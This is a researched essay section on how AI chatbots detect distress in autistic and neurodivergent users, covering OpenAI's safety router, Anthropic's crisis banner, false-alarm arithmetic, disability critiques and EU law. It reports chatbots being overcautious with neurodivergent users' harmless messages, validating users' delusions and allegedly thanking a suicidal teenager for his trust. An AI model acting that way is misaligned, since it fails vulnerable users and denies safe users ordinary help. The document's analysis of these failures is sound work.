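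Disclosure matters more when an assistant has memory features, because it can carry the information into later conversations. Seven participants welcomed this, since it saved them from explaining themselves again. But the information also came up where they didn't want it. One participant had mentioned that caregivers help in the morning, and the assistant now ends its reminders to drink water by telling the participant to have a caregiver loosen the bottle cap. Another researches topics for clients, and an assistant began to treat a client's details as the participant's own.

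If a model becomes more cautious whenever it knows that a user is autistic, memory could extend that caution to questions about jobs, travel and friendships for months after the user mentioned the diagnosis once. This could do more harm than bringing up an irrelevant detail from memory. This is an inference from two separate studies, and nobody seems to have tested it.

Withholding a diagnosis protects users only partly, because a system may still infer health information from other things they share. Taheri and colleagues describe earlier research on 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. The system had created 96% of the entries without being asked, and 35% of the users had health-related information stored. One participant believed that ChatGPT had inferred that they were blind from the documents they uploaded.

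Users can limit the risk in some ways. One autistic interviewee in the advice audit would disclose the diagnosis only in a temporary chat, so that it would not shape later answers, though the company may still keep a record of the chat. Another suggested asking the same question with and without the diagnosis and comparing the answers. This is a good habit, but a single pair is weak evidence because a model can give different answers to an identical question.

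Most of the autistic interviewees said they would disclose their diagnosis when asking for personal advice, including some who had strongly criticised the replies. Whether disclosure is worthwhile depends on the request. The customer whose father died would gain little by telling a phone company's assistant about a diagnosis, because "please just tell me how to close the account" is enough. Someone who asks a chatbot every week about friends, work and dating has more to gain from being understood, but would also get far more of the overcautious advice if the model gives the diagnosis too much weight.

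## How should a system look for distress when expression is an unreliable sign?

If a phone company's assistant misjudges a bereaved customer's distress, it may annoy them but can still close the account, whereas misjudging the distress of someone who is thinking about suicide can be fatal.

Suppose one user writes, "I've decided not to be around after March. Can you help me list who should get my books?" The wording is calm and orderly, but the message is alarming. Another user writes, "I am DYING, they moved the meeting AGAIN", and writes that way about most things. A system that looks for emotional intensity will miss the first user's distress (a false negative) and flag distress in the second user that isn't there (a false positive).

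People who know someone well can also miss that they are in danger when they seem composed. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who had worked in health policy, died by suicide in February 2025. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), her parents, her best friend and her therapist did not know how bad things had become, but she had told ChatGPT in conversations that ran to nearly 1,800 pages. ChatGPT recommended 988, the American crisis line, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. What someone writes can therefore contain evidence of distress that doesn't show in their manner, although that only helps if the system responds well.

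### What clinicians look for

*AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, describes how clinicians combine several kinds of evidence. They listen for explicit statements and for indirect ones, such as feeling like a burden or cut off from others. They also consider recent events, isolation and access to lethal means. The strongest predictor is past behaviour, especially earlier attempts and self-harm, and most AI systems have no record of it.

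Some of these signs depend on style more than others. The primer's linguistic cues include emotional words and heavier use of personal pronouns, but Rai and colleagues found the link between first-person pronouns and depression only among white participants. A statement like "Everyone would be better off without me" depends less on style, because it means much the same with or without an exclamation mark.

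Suicide is hard to predict even with good evidence. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention center, as saying that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk will die by suicide over the next couple of years. A detector can therefore at best identify people whom someone should check on.

Large population studies have found that autistic people die by suicide several times as often as other people, and surveys of autistic adults find high rates of suicidal thoughts and attempts. Yet the primer's list of groups at raised risk, which includes veterans, young people and people with several psychiatric conditions, doesn't mention autistic people.

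Researchers know less about how autistic people express suicidal thoughts. Some autistic people report that clinicians doubted them because they seemed calm or articulate, and some find the wording of standard suicide questionnaires hard to interpret. Alexithymia could also hide the danger, since a person might report not sleeping and wanting everything to stop without recognising this as despair. Nobody appears to have measured how often chatbots miss suicidal autistic users or wrongly flag those who are safe.

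Chatbots have had trouble with indirect signs of distress in general. *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, a report by the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, describes tests that imitated teenagers' conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. The chatbots missed scattered clues and did much worse in long conversations. They also tended to offer physical explanations for mental health problems, according to Axios' *Chatbots unsafe for teen mental health support* (2025). That tendency would be especially bad for a user who describes distress as a heavy chest or a lost appetite.

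### How ChatGPT rerouted emotional messages

In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a safety router in ChatGPT that could send a message to a different model from the one the user had selected. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", the router might switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed to take extra care (quoted in Willison, 2025). He said that the router chose a model separately for each message, that the switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

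The Decoder reported that OpenAI had earlier described the router as a safeguard for "acute distress". The term "emotional topics" covers far more than that. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025) describes how a user traced messages meant for GPT-5 to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety. According to The Decoder, even harmless emotional or personal messages often triggered the switch in this test. One user's test shows that this happened, but not how common it was.

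A router triggered by emotional topics would tend to flag someone who writes dramatically about everything, even when they aren't in distress. It could also miss the user with the list of books, whose message might look like a question about household organisation. OpenAI's announcements don't give the router's error rates, so nobody outside the company can tell how often either error happened.

By October, OpenAI's router was sending some sensitive messages to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, according to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025). OpenAI later removed automatic routing for free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan, which also ended the forwarding of their distressed messages. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router. The Decoder reports that OpenAI justified the removal by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant now scored better on safety benchmarks.

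### What neurodivergent users objected to

When OpenAI invited questions about GPT-5.1 on Reddit, many replies were complaints about the router. According to The Decoder, users said that venting about work, emotional statements with no suicidal intent, and violence in *Dungeons & Dragons* stories had triggered it. Neurodivergent users described overcautious reactions to neutral statements. One asked, "Why is your company discriminating against mentally ill & neurodivergent users?" and said that people who were safe wanted to vent and unmask in chat.

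The largest set of figures on these complaints comes from *GPT-4o Community Impact Survey* (2025). Duchesne and Xu recruited its 645 respondents through the hashtag #keep4o, used by people campaigning to keep the older model GPT-4o, and through a Reddit forum for complaints about ChatGPT. Both researchers disclose that they belong to the #keep4o campaign. Among current GPT-4o users, 55.1% of those with a disability or health condition said that routing had deprived them of necessary support at a critical moment, compared with 35.2% of those without one.

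These percentages can't be applied to ChatGPT users in general, because people who were angry about the change had the most reason to answer. The gap between the groups is also hard to interpret. Users with conditions may have been routed wrongly more often, relied on GPT-4o more, or had more crises in which rerouting was appropriate. The survey didn't compare anyone's messages with the router's decisions.

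The survey is still useful for identifying kinds of harm to look for. Of 78 autistic respondents, 87% valued being able to write to GPT-4o without "translating" themselves, and 54% valued its predictability. For these users, an unannounced change of model could be disruptive even if the new model's answer was good. Most current GPT-4o users surveyed also said that routing made them censor themselves (86%) or avoid personal and difficult topics (77%). If this happens widely, wrongly flagging users now could make real distress harder to detect later, because users who expect to be flagged may stop describing how they feel.

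### What OpenAI's figures measure

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. NPR calculates that this would be about 1.35 million people out of 900 million weekly users. OpenAI also estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of emergencies related to psychosis or mania.

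The 0.15% figure covers people whose words OpenAI's system recognised as explicit. It leaves out people at risk who hint, write about their bodies or say nothing, and it may include people the system misread. OpenAI says in a footnote that detecting a useful share of dangerous conversations requires tolerating some false positives. It also warns that the estimates could change a lot as its methods improve.

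According to the same page, clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable. They were not judging which users were at risk. Two people who approved half of the replies at random would agree 50% of the time, so this is only moderate agreement. In OpenAI's automated tests, an updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. If clinicians often disagree about which replies are good, small differences in such scores don't mean much.

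### Anthropic's banner

Anthropic also uses automated detection, but its consumer app shows a banner instead of switching models. In December 2025, Anthropic described a classifier, a small AI model that scans Claude.ai conversations for signs that crisis resources might help. The banner directs the user to a helpline or trained counsellor through a network covering more than 170 countries.

Under Anthropic's written protocol, the classifier looks for possible suicidal thoughts, fiction centred on suicide, and users who want to help someone else. A novelist may therefore see a crisis banner even when the system is working as intended. The banner is much less intrusive than switching the novelist to a different model or ending the conversation.

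Anthropic tested its models without the instructions they normally receive on Claude.ai. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages involving clear risk, but in only 86% of longer test conversations. The older Opus 4.1 scored 97.2% and 56%. A test using only single messages would have made the two models look almost equally good. The longer conversations also tested whether the model asked clarifying questions and offered resources without being overbearing, which matters when a user's tone is hard to interpret.

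Anthropic also reports that Opus 4.5 refused only 0.075% of harmless requests. This refusal rate doesn't measure the banner's false positives, because the model can answer a request while the banner appears beside it. The post gives no error rates for the classifier, either for users in general or for any particular group.

### What changed in 2026

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to connect warning signs within a conversation, and storing short "safety summaries" that carry those signs into later conversations. OpenAI says it keeps the summaries for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In its tests of risk spread across several conversations, safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39%. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some probably contained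 mistakes that could affect later conversations.

Since May 2026, adults have also been able to nominate a friend or relative whom ChatGPT may alert, as described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). If automated monitoring detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff review the case before any alert goes out. The alert gives a general reason but no transcript. According to OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, an alert may not reflect what the user is experiencing.

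Trusted Contact works only if people have set it up. When journalists tried it for NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), ChatGPT did not mention the feature to a new user, and its voice mode at first responded that there was no such feature. OpenAI confirmed that the feature did not work in voice mode, which excludes people who rely on speaking, including some who find typing difficult.

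Neither of OpenAI's May announcements mentions the router, so its current role for paying subscribers is unclear. GPT-4o is no longer available in ChatGPT; OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* set April 3, 2026 as the final date. Anthropic's protocol still describes the classifier and banner. Neither company describes adjusting detection to how an individual usually expresses emotion.

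Tests of teen accounts suggest more context doesn't guarantee a response to an obvious warning. For Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers set up more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's account, and explicitly disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. No parent received an alert, even after an hour. The testers received a few alerts on accounts with weeks of such conversations, and inferred the system relied on accumulated history. OpenAI told them that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. That explains some of the failures, but other accounts had been linked for longer.

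ChatGPT also failed to refer the teenager to help in more than a quarter of the cases where psychiatrists had decided in advance that it should. The tests were scripted, so they don't give a rate for real users. But a user's first explicit statement about suicide needs a response even if the system has no history to compare it with.

### How rare risk produces false alarms

Because few users are at risk in any week, even an accurate detector will mostly flag people who are safe. Suppose that 150 of 100,000 users are at risk. This matches OpenAI's 0.15%, although the true number could differ. A detector's sensitivity is the share of people at risk whom it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of everyone else whom it flags. The rates below are made up:

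| Detector | Found | Missed | Flagged wrongly | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sensitivity, 1% false positives | 135 | 15 | About 1,000 | 12% |
| 60% sensitivity, 3% false positives | 90 | 60 | About 3,000 | 3% |

Changing the threshold for a flag usually reduces one kind of error and increases the other. But if a detector's signals work less well for one group of users, it can make more of both errors in that group. If the second row described users with atypical expression, they would be four times as likely to be missed when at risk and three times as likely to be flagged when safe.

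The averages could hide this, as with the flat messages to the phone company. If these users made up 5% of the total and were at risk as often as everyone else, overall sensitivity would still be 88.5% and the overall false positive rate 1.1%.

Suppose instead that the group's risk were three times as high, or 450 people in 100,000. The second detector would find 270 of them and miss 180. The share of its flags that were correct would rise from 3% to about 8%, even though it would miss three times as many people. A company therefore needs to know how many people in each group its detector misses, as well as how many of its flags are correct.

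### Comparing users with themselves

One possible improvement is a person-specific baseline, a record of how an individual usually writes. Suppose the average message on a service has 40 words, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely lengths vary) of 15. The distance of an eight-word message from that average is:

z = (8 − 40) / 15 ≈ −2.1

A detector might treat this message as a sign of withdrawal because its length is 2.1 standard deviations below average, but it is normal for a user who averages eight words.

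Comparing someone with their own baseline can also reveal changes that a comparison with other people would hide. If someone who usually writes 70 words, with a standard deviation of 15, starts writing 35, that is only a third of a standard deviation below the population average but 2.3 standard deviations below their own. They may be withdrawing, or they may have started typing on a phone, so the system should pay attention to the change without treating it as a diagnosis.

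The baseline shouldn't override the content of a message. "I have decided to end my life tonight" is eight words, a normal length for the terse user, but it needs an immediate response.

A baseline can also be wrong from the start. Someone who joins a service during a severe depression may write eight-word messages for months, and the system will treat those short messages as normal for them. If they recover and later relapse, their messages will match the old baseline. Updating the baseline helps, but it can hide a slow decline. If someone's messages shorten by one word a week, a baseline averaged over the previous four weeks will stay 2.5 words above the current length, even after the messages have become 30 words shorter.

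Baselines also require the company to store information. Even without transcripts, a record of when someone became terse, stopped joking or wrote at 4 a.m. could reveal a lot about their health. OpenAI's safety summaries are the closest published example, but they record past safety concerns, not a user's ordinary style. A less intrusive system could let users write and edit their own note, such as "I'm usually blunt. If I stop asking questions, check on me." Such a note would help someone with alexithymia less.

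### The case for protective defaults

There are strong reasons for a system not to wait until an adult asks for help. Rottenberg hid how ill she was from people who would have wanted to help. People who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, as the psychologist Jennifer Lockman told NPR, and this can stop them from reaching out. Protection that a person has to find in the settings and switch on may not reach the people who most need it.

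Users may also be in danger without feeling distressed. *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (THE Journal, 2025) reports that OpenAI said it would improve ChatGPT's response to people who feel invincible after going without sleep. This can be a sign of mania, and someone in that state may feel wonderful and see no reason to ask for help. OpenAI introduced its safety routing system after numerous incidents in which ChatGPT validated users' delusions (Bellan, 2025, *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*). A chatbot that trusted a user's account of how they were doing could also validate their delusions.

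Showing an unnecessary banner is also a less serious error than missing distress, which can end in death. If autistic people are at higher risk of suicide, weakening protection out of respect for them would also harm many of them.

These reasons justify acting before a user asks, but not treating every emotional message as a possible emergency. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his death by suicide. According to eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*, the lawsuit alleges that he told ChatGPT it was the only one that knew of his suicide attempts, and that it thanked him for his trust. If that is accurate, his words were already explicit, and ChatGPT needed to respond properly to them rather than detect his emotional tone.

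### Choosing a response

When a user's tone may be misleading, the best safeguard is often to ask them directly. Saltz and Leibowicz describe QPR (question, persuade, refer), an approach used by crisis lines and volunteers that includes asking whether the person is thinking of hurting themselves and whether they have a plan. "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" is clearer than "Are you feeling safe?", which an autistic user might reasonably take as a question about whether their home is secure. Studies in which researchers or clinicians asked people about suicide have generally not found that asking makes suicidal thoughts worse, but this still needs to be tested when a chatbot asks.

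Suppose the better detector in the table flags 135 people at risk and about 1,000 who are not, and the assistant asks each of them directly. If 80% of those at risk and 2% of the others say yes, that makes 108 people at risk and about 20 others. About 84% of the yes answers would be correct, compared with 12% of the original flags. But 27 people at risk would say no, so the assistant should still take a farewell letter or a stated plan seriously after a denial. Asking also won't help the 15 people at risk whom the detector missed, unless the assistant asks about worrying statements that didn't trigger a flag.

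Asking everyone who sounds upset whether they are all right would be tiresome, especially for people who write intensely, who would be asked most often. An assistant could ask when the content suggests danger, such as when a user mentions giving away possessions, and otherwise respond to what the user wants. If a user explains that "I'm dying" is how they talk about meetings, the assistant should remember that for the rest of the conversation, but still respond if they later describe a plan to hurt themselves.

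Responses should become more intrusive only as the evidence gets stronger. Including a crisis number with an ordinary reply is reasonable on weak evidence, because the user can easily ignore it. Alerting another person requires much stronger evidence, along with human review and the user's earlier consent. An explicit, immediate plan can justify urging the user to call emergency services without trying milder steps first.

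Ending the conversation is a poor response even when the risk is real. Saltz and Leibowicz note that showing someone a crisis number and then cutting them off may amount to abandoning them. They add that some people avoid helplines because they fear police involvement or being held in hospital against their will. An assistant can keep listening while encouraging the user to contact someone, and ask what has made that difficult before.

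If a company does switch models, it should tell the user at the time, in a short notice that opens to show the reason. Naming the model only when asked helps only users who already suspect a switch. By the time of the Reddit complaints, users were seeing some replies labelled as retried with another model, which is better than no notice but doesn't explain the switch. A visible notice would also let users report mistakes, which would give the company evidence about whom it misreads.

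Opt-outs are harder to get right. In a follow-up by Duchesne and Xu, 94% of 108 respondents who used GPT-4o as an accessibility aid said they would sign a waiver in place of the router, 62% would accept unobtrusive safety pop-ups, and only 18% would accept escalation to a human. The respondents came from the same self-selected group, but their answers suggest that many objected more to losing control than to seeing safety information.

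A company could let users turn off model switching triggered by emotional tone, while still responding to explicit signs of danger. The obvious risk is that someone planning suicide will opt out to avoid interference. Delaying the change by a day or two would reduce that risk, while still letting someone opt out because they are tired of being rerouted for complaining about work.

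## Should AI systems infer emotion from expression at all?

Personal baselines, better thresholds and direct questions can all help a system estimate how a user feels. Some disability scholars doubt that it should make this estimate, however accurate it becomes. They worry about what companies do with the result and who decides which ways of feeling and behaving count as normal.

### Two models of disability

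In the medical model of disability, the problem lies in a person's body or mind, and the remedy is treatment. Disabled activists in Britain developed an alternative in the 1970s, which the sociologist Mike Oliver later named the social model. It separates a person's impairment from the disability that other people add by failing to accommodate it. Suppose a man with Parkinson's disease fails a video interview because his face barely moves. Someone applying the medical model would try to help his face move, perhaps with better medication, while someone applying the social model would change the interview.

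The choice of model affects what people build. In *Autism Robot Therapy, Remediation, and Mimetic Disabling*, Roderick (2024) argues that when people see autistic differences as deficits, therapies aim to bring the autistic person as close to "normal" as possible.

Some disabled scholars criticize the social model too. Tom Shakespeare, for example, has objected that some impairments would cause suffering in any society. Severe depression surely would, and so might alexithymia when it stops someone from noticing they are frightened.

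In *Enforcing Normalcy* (1995), Lennard Davis, a scholar of literature and disability, questions the idea of normality. He argues that the word "normal" acquired its modern meaning in English only around 1840. Earlier Europeans had measured people against an ideal, such as the body of a goddess in a painting, which nobody expected to match. Then the Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet described the "average man", and people began to expect most bodies to fall near the average. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, ranked people along the bell curve, so that some departures from the average counted as superior and others as defects.

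Emotion recognition can repeat the step Davis describes, from measuring what is common to judging people by it. For example, a developer might measure how most people show enthusiasm, and an employer might then mark down candidates who show it differently. But averages aren't harmful in themselves. An auditor needs to know what is typical to find out whom a system fails.

### Why equal accuracy may not be enough

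*What Is the Point of Fairness?* (Bennett and Keyes, 2019) applies this kind of criticism to AI. It starts from a common definition of fairness, under which a system is unfair if it gives different results for two similar cases only because one person is disabled. On that definition, unfairness is a fault in how the system was built, so the remedy is more representative data and better handling of outliers.

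They then take four objections to fairness from the philosopher Anna Lauren Hoffmann. Fairness is meant to improve the position of disadvantaged people, but it leaves out what more powerful people should give up. It requires clearly defined traits, although disabilities vary and many people choose not to disclose them. It usually covers one trait at a time, whereas a Black autistic woman may face problems that neither race nor autism explains alone. And it treats disadvantage as a feature of particular decisions, such as hiring, when people are held to the same standards of behaviour at school, at work and at the doctor's office.

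Bennett and Keyes's first case study is software that diagnoses autism from a child's facial expressions, emotiveness and repetitive movements. Developers train it on children who already have a diagnosis, who are disproportionately white and male, so it may miss autism in other children. More varied data could fix that, but the software would still strengthen clinicians' power to say who is autistic and give a patient's own account even less weight. Its developers also assume that early diagnosis helps, which Bennett and Keyes dispute because the label can expose a child to stigma and harmful therapies.

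In the second case, blind people use computer vision that describes the world to them, including the expressions on other people's faces. Bennett and Keyes still object that the device can take over judgements the user would otherwise make, since people often trust such systems even when other information contradicts them. Using surveillance technology for a good cause can also make it harder to criticise. They conclude that designers should ask about justice, meaning who holds power over whom, and should sometimes withhold a technology.

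The argument applies fairly easily to emotion recognition. Suppose a call centre uses software to score how cheerful its staff sound, and the scores match listeners' opinions 90% of the time for both autistic and non-autistic staff. The software is equally accurate for both groups, but if listeners hear a flat voice as unfriendly, the software will repeat their mistake. Even if it measured felt emotion perfectly, the company could use it to cut unhappy employees' pay.

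Bennett and Keyes show that accuracy is not enough. It still matters, because a system that misses suicidal autistic users harms them however power is distributed. Their argument about diagnosis is less persuasive, since many autistic people want a diagnosis and have waited years for one, and it is often the only way to get support.

### Who counts as a reliable speaker?

In *Automating autism*, Keyes (2020) asks whose accounts of autistic experience developers accept. Keyes, who is autistic, analysed 82 papers on diagnosing autism with machine learning, along with publicity and press coverage about Daivergent, a company that hires autistic people to label AI training data. These sources repeatedly described autistic people as bad at communicating and at understanding others.

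Keyes explains how that description can discredit what autistic people say about themselves. An influential theory holds that autistic people lack a "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others think and feel. Some philosophers add that we understand others by imagining ourselves in their place. If so, someone who can't understand others may not understand themselves either. Their account of their own needs then looks unreliable, so developers ask someone else what they need.

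In the papers, a parent often spoke for the autistic person. One study called parents the "participants", although its data covered autistic people up to the age of 17. Another team designed its screening app for parents, carers and health professionals, and made no provision for self-assessment. Autistic people almost never spoke in the Daivergent material. The founders cited their autistic relatives as the source of their expertise.

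The evidence is limited because Keyes interpreted the texts alone, and researchers who study two-year-olds have little choice but to ask parents. Still, the concern applies directly to emotion recognition. If an autistic user says "I'm not angry" but the software classifies them as angry, a developer who thinks autistic people don't know their own feelings will tend to trust the software.

People with alexithymia have trouble naming their feelings, which makes this question harder. But their difficulty doesn't make a machine's guess correct, and it is a better reason to help them work out what is going on than to overrule them.

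According to Keyes, common principles of AI ethics do not address this problem. Transparency and accountability depend on harmed people being able to complain and being believed. Any system that relies on users to correct it depends on the same things.

### Stop inferring emotion

One response is to stop inferring emotion from expression. Faces are weak evidence of feeling even among typical people, as Barrett and colleagues showed, and those with the most reason to buy the software are often employers, schools and police forces, which have power over the people it is used on. The EU's data protection authorities took nearly this position on the draft AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* reports that they called using AI to infer emotions "highly undesirable" and wanted it banned, except for specified health and research purposes.

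Opponents of a ban can reply that it would leave the judgement to humans, who also misread autistic people and are harder to audit. This is a serious objection, because an interviewer who dislikes a flat voice may never realise it. But a candidate rejected by one interviewer can hope the next will be different, while software bought by many employers may repeat the same mistake everywhere. Employers can also respond to biased interviewers by scoring answers on their content, without automating the reading of faces.

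A ban would also deny disabled people help they may want in reading others. A blind person in a meeting may want to know that a colleague is frowning, and some autistic people want a second opinion on an expression they find ambiguous. In a randomised trial with 71 autistic children (Voss and colleagues, 2019), caregivers reported greater improvement in social skills among children who used smart glasses that identified family members' expressions than among those who didn't. This is some evidence of benefit, but it relies on caregivers' observations and doesn't show what the children wanted. Nobody seems to know how many disabled adults would choose such a tool.

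Assistive tools that label other people's emotions have the same validity problem as other emotion recognition systems. An autistic employee whose glasses wrongly label a colleague "angry" may apologise unnecessarily, and may trust the label more than their own impression. The colleague, who may have an unusual face, also hasn't agreed to have their expression analysed. A safer aid would describe what is visible, such as "her brows are lowered and she has stopped talking", and leave the interpretation to the user. This would give the user information that sighted or non-autistic colleagues already have.

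### Improve it with inclusive data

Others would keep emotion recognition and make it work for more people. Companies already use it, so reducing its errors could help people now, whereas a ban might take years or never come. Better data appears to help, since retraining on palsy patients' faces raised accuracy for that group by 43 percentage points.

In *Improving Inclusivity for Emotion Recognition Based on Face Tracking*, Ellenberg and Krug (2025) call for data that includes neurodivergent people, spontaneous as well as acted expressions, weaker and stronger displays, and mixtures of emotions. They say it is unclear how to record natural expressions ethically, especially of negative emotions. Researchers could evoke some emotions in people who had agreed to it, but people may express themselves differently when they know a camera is on. Volunteers could send in home videos and label their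 own feelings, but this would take a lot of work and might not yield enough good footage.

Even if researchers solved this, more data would not help where a face or voice carries no signal of emotion, and it would not stop an employer from using an accurate reading unjustly. It could also give employers a way to screen out autistic people, because a model that interprets an autistic candidate's expression correctly must either be given this information as input or detect that the candidate is autistic. Nobody has shown that such screening happens with emotion recognition, but a company that collects disabled people's expressions in the name of inclusion should have to rule it out.

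Inclusive data is therefore necessary for any emotion-reading tool that people have good reason to keep, but it doesn't supply the reason.

### Infer only with consent and correction

Ellenberg and Krug also propose giving users control, in their case over virtual reality software that tracks a person's face and animates an avatar to match. Their proposed system would show users how it reads them so they could check it. It would calibrate to each person at the start and keep adjusting as they corrected it. Users whose faces move little could turn up the intensity of their avatar's expressions, or trigger an expression by hand when the software missed it. They could also switch recognition off. Ellenberg and Krug insist that a system should not push people to change how they express themselves, because "there is no correct way to do so".

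This three-page workshop paper proposes the system but does not build or test it. But the idea suits avatars well, because the user wants to show other people something and is the best judge of what that is. Someone with facial palsy could have an avatar that smiles when they mean to smile.

Consent protects people less when they can't safely refuse. A job applicant who is allowed to decline emotion analysis might reasonably expect the employer to hold a refusal against them. Letting people correct the system's reading has similar limits, since an employer could treat "I wasn't bored" as an excuse. Correcting a system also takes effort, and people with atypical expression would have to do it most often. Someone with alexithymia may not know whether the reading is wrong, and might adopt the label the system shows them. Designers could reduce that risk by having the system ask "Does any of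 this fit?" and offer "I don't know" as an answer.

In most cases, whether an AI system should infer emotion depends on who uses the result. Consent and correction can justify inference when the user controls the tool and can ignore the result without penalty. When an employer, school or insurer uses the result against someone, neither consent nor better data removes the objection, and the case for stopping inference is much stronger.

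### Can a chatbot avoid inferring emotion?

A company can switch off software that scores faces, but it is harder to say what switching off emotion inference would mean for a chatbot, because a chatbot has to choose a tone. If a customer says their father died on Tuesday, a chatbot that replies with a breezy "Sure thing!" assumes they are untroubled, while one that writes a long paragraph about unbearable loss assumes they are devastated. Many people would find it cold if the chatbot didn't mention the death, even though that may seem neutral.

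Language models may also learn emotional information without being trained to. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI trained a model only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and found that a single unit tracked whether a review was positive or negative. The tone of a text helps to predict what comes next, so a model that predicts well is likely to represent tone. A developer could stop a chatbot from naming emotions without removing that information from the model.

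A ban on all emotional inference would be unworkable for a chatbot, but a chatbot can choose a reply with much less than a diagnosis of the user's mood. For example, "I'm sorry about your father. I can close the account now" suits a customer who is grieving, numb or relieved. The reply follows a social convention about death, so the chatbot doesn't have to guess what the customer feels. Some customers may find even brief condolences unwelcome, but the mistake would be small and easy to correct.

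How a company uses an inference about emotion matters more than whether the model makes one. If the model only words a sentence slightly more gently, the effect is unlikely to outlast the conversation. But a record stating that the customer is "low in affect" can change how the company treats them next month, and they may never see it. Developers can't easily prevent inferences that shape a model's wording, but they can decide not to create the record, show it to staff, or let it change the price or service a customer gets.

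### What companies have withdrawn

In June 2022, Microsoft stopped offering emotion inference to general customers of its Face service, which Rhue had found rated Black basketball players as more contemptuous than white ones. New customers lost access at once, and existing customers had until June 30, 2023. Microsoft cited the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are, the difficulty of generalising from faces across regions and populations, and privacy. It kept the capability for accessibility purposes, including in Seeing AI, its app that describes the surroundings to blind people, although the scientific problem it cited applies equally to those uses.

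HireVue, which sells video interview software, announced in January 2021 that it had dropped facial analysis from its assessments. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, had complained about the company to the US Federal Trade Commission in 2019. HireVue gave a commercial reason for the change, saying that its language analysis had improved so much that facial analysis no longer added significant value. That reason left the company free to keep scoring what candidates said.

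Speech can raise similar problems. In March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed a complaint for D.K., a Deaf Indigenous woman who had sought promotion at the software company Intuit. According to the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), she had worked there for several years and received bonuses and praise for her communication. Intuit required a HireVue video interview for the new post. The complaint alleges that the system was unlikely to recognise a deaf applicant's speech accurately and would probably score her lower as a result.

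D.K., who is Deaf, also alleges that Intuit refused her request for human captioning and that parts of the interview had no subtitles, which would have left her unable to hear some of the questions. Law and the Workplace's *Another legal challenge to an AI interviewing tool* (2025) reports her allegation that, after rejecting her, Intuit passed on AI-generated feedback advising her to "practice active listening".

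Both companies called the complaint meritless. Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all applicants, and HireVue said Intuit had not used HireVue's AI assessment for this interview. If HireVue is right, the claim about automated scoring fails, but the claim about captions is unaffected. The ACLU filed the complaint with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, according to HR Dive. No decision from either agency appears to be public, and the federal agency keeps such charges confidential.

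The complaint is about speech recognition and access, not emotion inference. But it means an employer can't assume an automated interview is fair to people with atypical expression just because the software no longer analyses faces.

### What EU law now forbids

The EU's AI Act treats emotion recognition differently depending on whose emotions are inferred and from what data. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The law's preamble cites scientific weaknesses and the imbalance of power between employers and workers, or schools and students, which are the same two concerns behind the case for stopping.

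The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* also apply the ban to job applicants and prospective students. The ban stops a call centre from using voice to track its employees' anger, but not its customers'. The guidelines also distinguish observing an expression from inferring an emotion, so software that concludes a newsreader is happy qualifies as emotion recognition, but software that only counts the newsreader's smiles does not.

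The ban covers only inference from biometric data, meaning data about a person's physical or behavioural characteristics. This includes faces, voices, posture and typing rhythm, but not the content of written text. The Act does not count pain or fatigue as emotions, so a system that infers tiredness from a still face is not an emotion recognition system under the Act, although it could misread someone with hypomimia much as an emotion recognition system could.

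There are exceptions for medical and safety reasons, which the European Commission interprets narrowly. Safety means protecting life and health, not preventing theft. An employer may not monitor staff for burnout, depression or general stress, even with good intentions. It might, however, measure stress in someone operating dangerous machinery, as long as it never uses the data to judge their performance.

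Tools that help autistic, blind or deaf employees and students fall within the medical exception. This benefits people who want them, but it classifies help with access as medicine, which an advocate of the social model of disability would find odd. It is also unclear whether an ordinary app that interprets colleagues' expressions would qualify, because the same guidelines limit "therapeutic uses" to certified medical devices.

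Other emotion recognition is lawful in principle but counts as "high-risk", which brings duties such as documentation, human oversight and monitoring. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the new date is December 2, 2027, according to a law firm's summary, ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). EU governments gave final approval to the changes to the Act in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

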